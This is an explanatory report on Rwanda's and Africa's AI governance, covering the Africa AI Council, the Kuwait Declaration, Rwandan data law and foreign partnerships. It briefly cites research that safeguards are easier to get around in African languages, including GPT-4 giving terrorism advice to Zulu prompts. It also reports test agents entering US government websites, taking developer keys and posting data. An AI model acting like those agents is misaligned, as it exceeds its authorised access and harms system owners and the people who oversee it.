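Smart Africa announced the council in Rabat on 4 February 2025 and planned to unveil its 15 members in Kigali (TechAfrica News, 2025), but it did not do so. The summit endorsed the council only "in principle", according to *Milestone as Qhala launches Africa AI Declaration at global summit* (Etyang, 2025).

In June 2025 Koné explained the council's purpose at the Internet Governance Forum, a UN meeting held that year in Norway. The captions published as IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025) are imperfect, but his five tasks are clear:

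- **Computing power:** whether African countries together have enough capacity to train models on their own data.
- **Datasets:** how to use the continent's data, which Koné considered the world's leading new source for training AI.
- **Algorithms:** how to prevent cultural bias. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, and Koné feared that models trained on them by outsiders would carry the outsiders' assumptions.
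- **Governance:** how to align national strategies, which about 19 countries then had, with the African Union's strategy, UN recommendations and European safeguards.
- **Markets:** how to keep more of the business in Africa. Koné said that over 1,000 African startups were downloading foreign models and training them on servers outside the continent.

He wanted Africa to pursue the most useful AI, not necessarily the most powerful. He put farming, healthcare and education first because the continent had gained about a billion people since 1980 and had not built schools and hospitals at the same rate.

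Smart Africa's board formally established the council in November 2025. By then its themes had changed to the declaration's six areas of infrastructure, data, markets, talent, investment and governance, and algorithms were no longer a separate theme. More than 400 people had applied to join, according to allAfrica's *The Smart Africa's Board Unveils the inaugural Africa AI Council* (2025), a Smart Africa press release. The board chose seven ministers, including Ingabire, and eight independent members. The membership was therefore already settled when News Ghana said in January 2026 that the council's structure was still unclear, but the statement was fair about the council's authority, since its mandate is to make recommendations.

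Four of the council's eight independent members work for Google, Microsoft, the French telecoms group Orange or the Gates Foundation. They bring expertise and access to money. But Smart Africa presents the council as a step towards digital sovereignty, and companies that sell cloud services and AI models have an interest in how far African governments try to replace them.

The council held its first in-person meeting in March 2026, at a mobile-industry conference in Barcelona, but there is little evidence of results. According to Wolfenden's *Smart Africa Highlights Key Outcomes from Africa AI Council’s First In-Person Meeting* (2026), a Smart Africa director spoke afterwards of progress on policy coordination, training and partnerships, though the report describes no decision. On 1 December 2026, Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance launched a network of officials and experts to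 help the council's six working groups with specific problems. In the announcement, the partners gave no dates for the first projects and did not explain how they would choose participants, according to Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026).

Safety has no working group of its own. A month after the summit, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo (2025), in *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, predicted that the council would avoid heavy regulation because it emphasizes innovation. They asked it to convene experts on safety and security and then create a permanent regional task force, partly because models make more false claims in African languages than in English and users can more easily get round the safeguards. For example, GPT-4 gave advice on terrorism in response to prompts in Zulu. The governance group could take up this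 work, but it would then have to cover safety along with data flows, national policies and other governance issues.

### What Rwanda gained

Rwanda's clearest gain was influence over the institutions that came out of the summit. Kagame chairs the Smart Africa board, Ingabire sits on the council, and C4IR Rwanda helps develop the council's strategy and provide its secretariat, according to Wiaterek and colleagues. Smart Africa had announced the council two months before the summit, so Rwanda would probably have had much of this influence without hosting.

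The Gates Foundation's initial $7.5 million for the AI Scaling Hub was one eight-thousandth of the sum in the declaration, but it had a named donor and a signed agreement. UNDP's representative in Rwanda also told the summit that her organisation was helping the government to establish an "AI Authority". The Cabinet approved the National AI Agency fourteen months later, so officials had evidently been planning a body of this kind well before then.

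Rwanda hosted the discussion about African computing power, but the largest computing project discussed in Kigali was planned for other countries. Shortly before the summit, Masiyiwa's company Cassava Technologies announced an "AI factory" with the chipmaker NVIDIA. Cassava planned to start in South Africa and expand to Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria, according to African Business' *Africa forges own AI path at Kigali summit*.

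Outside observers valued the meeting mostly for its symbolism. Bilal Mateen, chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, told African Business that it was important to see African leaders discussing the opportunity after so many summits among rich countries. Darlington Akogo, who runs a Ghanaian health-AI company, thought the summit had succeeded with development funders. He said venture capitalists were there looking for deals, but the high cost of running AI in Africa sometimes put them off. Menzi Ndhlovu, an analyst at the consultancy Signal Risk, questioned the emphasis on AI while many countries still lack basic telephone and electricity networks. Kagame partly conceded that point in his speech by putting connectivity and power first.

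Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo may have reduced what the country gained. In Brookings' *AI is not Africa's savior*, an analyst who attended linked the conflict to the absence of prominent funders of African AI, though the funders have not confirmed this. Semafor's *Africa's AI ambitions take the spotlight in Rwanda* also mentions diplomatic concerns about Rwanda's role in the region, but credits Kagame's government with making the country a main venue for the continent's discussions of AI. Congo's absence from the list of signatories may reflect the dispute, but Tanzania is also missing, so a country could be absent for other reasons.

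Rwanda has remained part of these discussions since. In 2026 organisers named it co-chair of the AI session at the Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi, according to The New Times' *Rwanda to co-chair AI session at Africa Forward Summit in Nairobi*. Closing the Kigali summit, Rugege had asked delegates to make sure that "next time we meet" they could report on infrastructure built and companies expanded. By early December 2026 there was no sign of a second Global AI Summit on Africa.

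## What does Iradukunda argue about African AI governance, data and inclusion?

Iradukunda's fullest known statement on AI policy comes from the Digital Cooperation Organization (DCO) General Assembly, held in Kuwait City on 4 and 5 February 2026. The DCO is an intergovernmental body for the digital economy whose 16 members include Rwanda, Ghana, Morocco, Nigeria and several Gulf states. iAfrica reported Iradukunda's remarks without quoting them directly, so its article is good evidence of the topics but weaker evidence of the wording.

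### The argument in Kuwait

Iradukunda said Rwanda aims to be a regional hub for applied AI, which means using AI in particular services more than researching new models. This is narrower than the National AI Policy's vision of a global centre for AI research and innovation, and it suits a country that scores well on governance and poorly on infrastructure. He said the hub would need infrastructure, skills and adoption, but the article gives no dates or budget for any of them.

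Iradukunda favoured regulatory frameworks that promote both safety and economic growth. Few governments would disagree, and the hard cases are those where the two conflict. For example, a long trial of a diagnostic tool would catch more errors but delay its use in short-staffed clinics. The reported remarks include no rule for deciding such cases.

Two weeks later, Ingabire was the Rwandan speaker on a panel at an AI summit in India (Digital Watch, *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*, 2026; the transcript garbles her surname in the introduction). She said the government first looks for the uses of AI that would bring the biggest benefits, then writes rules for the risks of each use as it builds. This avoids abstract laws that miss the real problems, but people may already be relying on a system before the rules for it exist.

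Iradukunda also wanted Rwanda to judge AI by real-world outcomes, not experiments alone, and pointed to progress in healthcare, agriculture, education and financial technology. This was a common theme among officials at the time. In Kuwait, ministers resolved to concentrate on "demonstrating measurable outcomes". Benamara (2026) reports in *Government of Rwanda Deepens AI Strategy Through Capacity-Building Initiative* that MINICT used similar language in March, when it trained the government's chief digital officers in AI. ITWeb Africa's *Rwanda advances digital and AI agenda* reports that Ingabire also promised measurable outcomes from a planned Digital and AI Compact, a national roadmap she presented at a World Bank event.

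The phrase therefore reveals little about Iradukunda personally. But he had made a similar point to senators in October 2025, when he told them to expect the AI Scaling Hub's first applications to be running in 2026. Practical delivery is the concern he has raised most clearly with different audiences.

Finally, Iradukunda argued that developing economies need strong global partnerships to close gaps in infrastructure and skills. Rwanda's experience supports the claim that they need partnerships, since most of its AI programmes rely on foreign money and expertise. It is less clear whether partnerships close the gaps or make the country permanently dependent on its partners, and the reported speech did not address this.

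At the same event, William Kabogo, Kenya's cabinet secretary for information, communications and the digital economy, gave a different reason for cooperation. He said the risks of AI increasingly cross national borders and no country can manage them alone. Iradukunda saw cooperation as a way to obtain resources, and Kabogo also saw it as a way to control harm. The two positions are compatible, and Kabogo shared Iradukunda's interest in skills and public services. But Kabogo's argument would still apply to a country with plenty of computing power and engineers, while the need Iradukunda described would shrink as Rwanda grew richer.

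### What the Kuwait Declaration commits Rwanda to

Rwanda was among the members that adopted the Digital Cooperation Organization's *Kuwait Declaration* (2026) on 5 February. It names inequality, bias, discrimination, privacy and security as the risks of AI. Most of its clauses welcome, endorse or encourage work that the DCO had already begun, and it has no penalties. The main provisions on AI and data are:

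- **Ethics:** members endorsed a guidebook to help policymakers turn the DCO's ethical principles into national policies and laws.
- **Readiness:** eight members already use the DCO's online AI readiness toolkit, and the declaration encourages the others to adopt it.
- **Data flows:** members approved a model agreement on digital trade, which they can adapt in their own negotiations, and welcomed standard contract clauses for moving data across borders.
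- **Data embassies:** members welcomed progress on a Bahraini scheme that would let a country keep data on servers abroad without giving up sovereignty over it.

DCO members will meet in Pakistan in early 2027 to review progress on the organisation's four-year agenda. Some of the results reported in Kuwait show how easily measuring progress can become just counting participants. A DCO programme for women's businesses, which operates in Rwanda and three other countries, had trained over 5,000 small firms and brought over 1,000 onto online sales platforms. These figures don't measure whether any of the firms earned more.

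Rwanda also gained a seat on the DCO's seven-member Executive Committee for 2026. Deemah AlYahya, the DCO's Secretary-General, said that members were "initiating negotiations toward an AI Treaty" (Digital Cooperation Organization, 2026). The declaration does not mention a treaty, so supporting it does not show that Rwanda has agreed to negotiate one.

### Data, identity and inclusion in the 2025 newsletter

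Iradukunda's signed note in MINICT's newsletter for April to August 2025 is the main source for his views on data and inclusion. Apart from its lines on the Kigali summit, the note is about Rwandans' access to digital services. He credited the new National Data Sharing Policy with making public services "more efficient, responsive, and citizen-centered", and praised holiday coding courses for young people and a national digital skills programme.

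That programme, the Digital Ambassadors, began with 50 young trainers in 2017 and now has more than 2,000. According to the ministry, they have taught basic digital skills to more than 3.2 million of Rwanda's about 14 million people, and digital literacy rose from 10 per cent in 2017 to more than 75 per cent in 2024. The newsletter does not include the ministry's definition of digital literacy.

Iradukunda also wrote, prematurely, that the rollout of the Digital ID "is connecting citizens to essential services". According to an article in the same newsletter, pre-enrolment started on 7 August 2025, when people could begin checking their civil records before giving fingerprints, face scans and iris scans. The note mentions only the benefits of such a system, which can include people who lack other documents but can also exclude anyone whose records are wrong.

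Inclusion in this note means having the skills, identity documents and connections to use what the government offers. It does not cover giving citizens a say in which AI systems the government adopts.

Iradukunda's note ends with its most explicit line on inclusion, a wish that "every Rwandan can fully participate in a future defined by innovation and inclusivity". The line may not be his own. Eraste Rurangwa, who succeeded him as Permanent Secretary, ended his note in the next MINICT newsletter with the same words. Staff probably reused the text, so it is better evidence of the ministry's message than of either man's thinking. Rurangwa's note also called for "a sovereign AI ecosystem built by Africa and for Africa", which readers could easily misattribute to Iradukunda.

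Other sources add little. In November 2025, Iradukunda (2025) opened a speech at an International Telecommunication Union (ITU) conference in Baku by calling for a digital economy that benefits "all of humanity". The Rwanda Internet Governance Forum is a yearly meeting in Kigali where officials, companies and civil society discuss internet policy. Its reports, Rwanda Internet Governance Forum (2023) and Rwanda Internet Governance Forum (2024), record speeches by Ingabire but do not mention Iradukunda.

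### The law behind Rwanda's position on data

Rwanda's Law No. 058/2021 on the Protection of Personal Data and Privacy governs how organisations collect, use and process information about people. It also requires them to store personal data in Rwanda unless the supervisory authority, the National Cyber Security Authority, permits storage abroad.

The storage rule gives the government some control over where personal data goes, but it can be expensive in a country with few data centres. Participants at the 2024 forum in Kigali recognised this and recommended investment in local infrastructure and a framework for keeping data in the country that would balance security, access and cost.

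The National Data Sharing Policy, launched in May 2025, addresses the difficulty public bodies have in obtaining useful data from one another. UNDP lists fragmented data systems among the obstacles to AI in Rwanda. IAPP's *Rwanda charts a new course for government data sharing* gives the example of health facilities sharing anonymised records of infectious diseases, which could help officials spot an epidemic sooner.

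Under the policy, government institutions follow a common procedure for requesting and exchanging data, and must comply with the 2021 law. Cenfri's *Introduction to the Rwanda National Data Sharing Policy* lists a standard application form, a sharing agreement and the Five Safes among its annexes. The Five Safes is a framework, common in official statistics, for checking a project's purpose, the people involved, the data, where they will use it and what results they will release. MINICT oversees the policy, and its newsletter reported a new Data Governance Unit and an investment of 10 billion Rwandan francs in common standards and safeguards.

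Iradukunda defended data sharing as a way to improve public services, and sharing does make data more useful. It also makes mistakes more harmful, because an official or intruder with access to linked records can learn far more about a person than from any single record. The safeguards therefore matter as much as the platform, but Iradukunda's note does not discuss them.

Neither the law nor the policy fully settles what a foreign AI company may do with Rwandan data. The law covers only personal data, so it does not protect crop prices or rainfall records, which could also help train an AI system. The ministry describes the policy as rules for exchanges between government institutions. Much will therefore depend on the contracts Rwanda signs with its partners.

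### Data sovereignty and foreign partners

Rwanda's strongest public statements on sovereignty come from Iradukunda's colleagues. Prime Minister Justin Nsengiyumva told a financial technology forum in Kigali that African countries must take control of the digital infrastructure behind their finances (Nkurunziza, 2026, *Digital Sovereignty*). In September 2026 he proposed tests for whether a country takes part in the AI economy or is only a market for it (Whitehead, 2026, *'A Market, Not a Participant'*). Kagame had drawn the same contrast at the Kigali summit.

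Ingabire applied the idea to the terms Rwanda sets for partners. She said in India that Rwanda would not let a foreign company train its system on Rwandan data and "just leave us with an application". The company would have to train Rwandans and develop the system with them. She also said that the government was building safeguards into a national data hub from the start, rather than waiting for a crisis to ask who was using the data. Her condition for foreign companies would make Rwanda less dependent on each partner over time, and Iradukunda's reported argument for partnerships lacked a way to do that.

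Rwanda's partners are powerful, however. In early 2026, Rwanda and the AI company Anthropic signed a three-year memorandum to bring AI into public health, education and government, according to GovInsider's *Africa's biggest AI risk isn't being left behind. It's being misread*. Two months earlier, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation, the AI Scaling Hub's first funder, had announced Horizon 1000. The $50 million programme begins in Rwanda and aims to equip 1,000 African clinics with AI tools by 2028, according to allAfrica.

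At the IGF in June 2025, Neema Iyer, founder of the Ugandan civil society organisation Pollicy, asked questions that apply well to such programmes: who funds an AI system, who benefits, who is left behind, and whether anyone consulted the community or measures the effects. Iyer wanted mandatory public interest assessments before deployment, and wanted civil society to take part in procurement and track foreign funding.

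For Horizon 1000, the funders are known and patients could benefit a great deal, since sub-Saharan Africa is short of about 5.6 million health workers. OpenAI could also gain experience in a new market and a better reputation from health work. The question about measurement matters most for Iradukunda's position, because if he wants Rwanda to judge AI by its results, someone other than the supplier and the funder should check them.

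Carl Mabuka, the software company manager who has written about Rwanda's shortage of AI specialists, proposed a stricter test in a column that allAfrica republished in October 2026. The column began with OpenAI's statement on 25 September that some AI agents it was testing had entered US government websites. At the Department of Education, the agents found developer keys that unlock government data. At the Securities and Exchange Commission, they collected information and posted it elsewhere online. The department found no damage and the commission said no private information was involved, but OpenAI stopped training its newest models.

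Mabuka asked what would happen if a foreign agent did something similar inside a Rwandan system. An American regulator can take an American company to court in the United States, but a Rwandan official would be complaining to a company in California. Mabuka wanted the National AI Agency to decide where logs of an agent's actions will be kept and which Rwandan office will respond. The test for Horizon 1000 is whether a Rwandan official can take back control "without phoning California" when the project reaches its thousandth clinic.

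This test combines several kinds of control. A health ministry that holds the passwords and network connections can stop using a foreign tool whenever it likes. Keeping the clinics working afterwards is much harder, and so is finding out what went wrong if the supplier has the logs. Running an openly available model on servers in Rwanda would help with both, but would require computing power that the country largely lacks. None of this would stop an agent that entered from outside without permission, as in the American case. Rwanda would need strong cybersecurity and help from other governments for that, which is close to Kabogo's argument about risks that cross borders.

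Storing data in Rwanda is therefore only part of sovereignty. Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese AI expert working with the African Union on its AI strategy, warned of "colonial AI" in an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Colonial AI* (2026). Ndiaye compared AI in Africa with the historical control of resources, knowledge and the terms of exchange. Rwanda's data law deals mainly with one resource, data. Ingabire's conditions on training and joint development address knowledge, but only if her government can hold larger, richer partners to them.

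### Who represents Rwanda abroad

Rwanda also worked with Singapore to develop the AI Playbook for Small States, which they launched in New York in September 2024. The non-binding playbook collects lessons from countries with few specialists and small budgets. MINICT worked on it for Rwanda while Iradukunda was Permanent Secretary, but his role in it is unknown.

In July 2026 Rwanda took part in the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, where governments discussed AI with companies and researchers. The Embassy of Rwanda in Switzerland's *Rwanda Participates in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports that the minister, whom it calls Paula Musoni, attended the opening of the week's events. TechAfrica News (2026) used the same name in a report on her meeting with the Japanese ambassador. She is almost certainly Ingabire, because MINICT has only one full minister. The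 embassy's notice mentions responsible governance and inclusion but no Rwandan proposal.

Kagame was in Geneva the same week. In his speech to the AI for Good summit, he called for investment in infrastructure and skills and for AI governance that builds trust and transparency. On 8 July he helped launch the ITU's AI for Good Global Commission, which he co-chairs with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce. KT Press reported that Benioff described it as "a conversation" and not a rule-making body. The commission can give Rwanda access to influential people, but no power over AI developers.

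Rwanda will have a larger opportunity in 2027, when it chairs the Group of 77 and China, a coalition of 134 developing countries at the UN. allAfrica reports that Nsengiyumva led the delegation to the September 2026 meetings where Rwanda accepted the post, and that Ingabire took part in a session on AI. The chair coordinates members' positions, so Rwanda could put access to computing power or control over data high on the group's agenda. It would first have to persuade members with very different interests, including large countries with their own AI industries.

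### What "safety" covers

Iradukunda did not define safety in his reported remarks in Kuwait. He mentioned it while discussing AI in public services and business, so he probably meant that the systems people use should be reliable and should not harm them. In the 2025 newsletter, he used "safe" only when he said that KUSANYA, a campaign that collects electronic waste, promotes "safe and responsible technology use".

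The National AI Policy covers ethics more broadly. In an article carried by allAfrica, Moses Mugisha, the law student leader who wants an AI Act, lists the policy's five principles: doing good, avoiding harm, autonomy, justice and explicability, which requires regulators to understand how a system works. Avoiding harm could cover a catastrophe as well as a wrong diagnosis, but such a general principle does not show that the government has prepared for a catastrophe.

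None of Iradukunda's known remarks addresses severe risks from advanced AI, such as systems that help attackers make weapons or that escape their operators' control. This does not mean he dismisses those risks, since a journalist summarising a speech on development might well leave out such a remark. His job also gives him more reason to discuss clinics and classrooms than AI models built in California.

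Ingabire came closer to the subject in India, when the moderator asked whether a global compact on AI was possible. She said it was, if it reflected countries' different cultures and languages, and that it should include standards that are "non-negotiables" for everyone who builds or deploys AI, but she did not name any. Her method of writing rules for each use would not easily produce such standards, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid can do so whether a government bought it for hospitals or schools.
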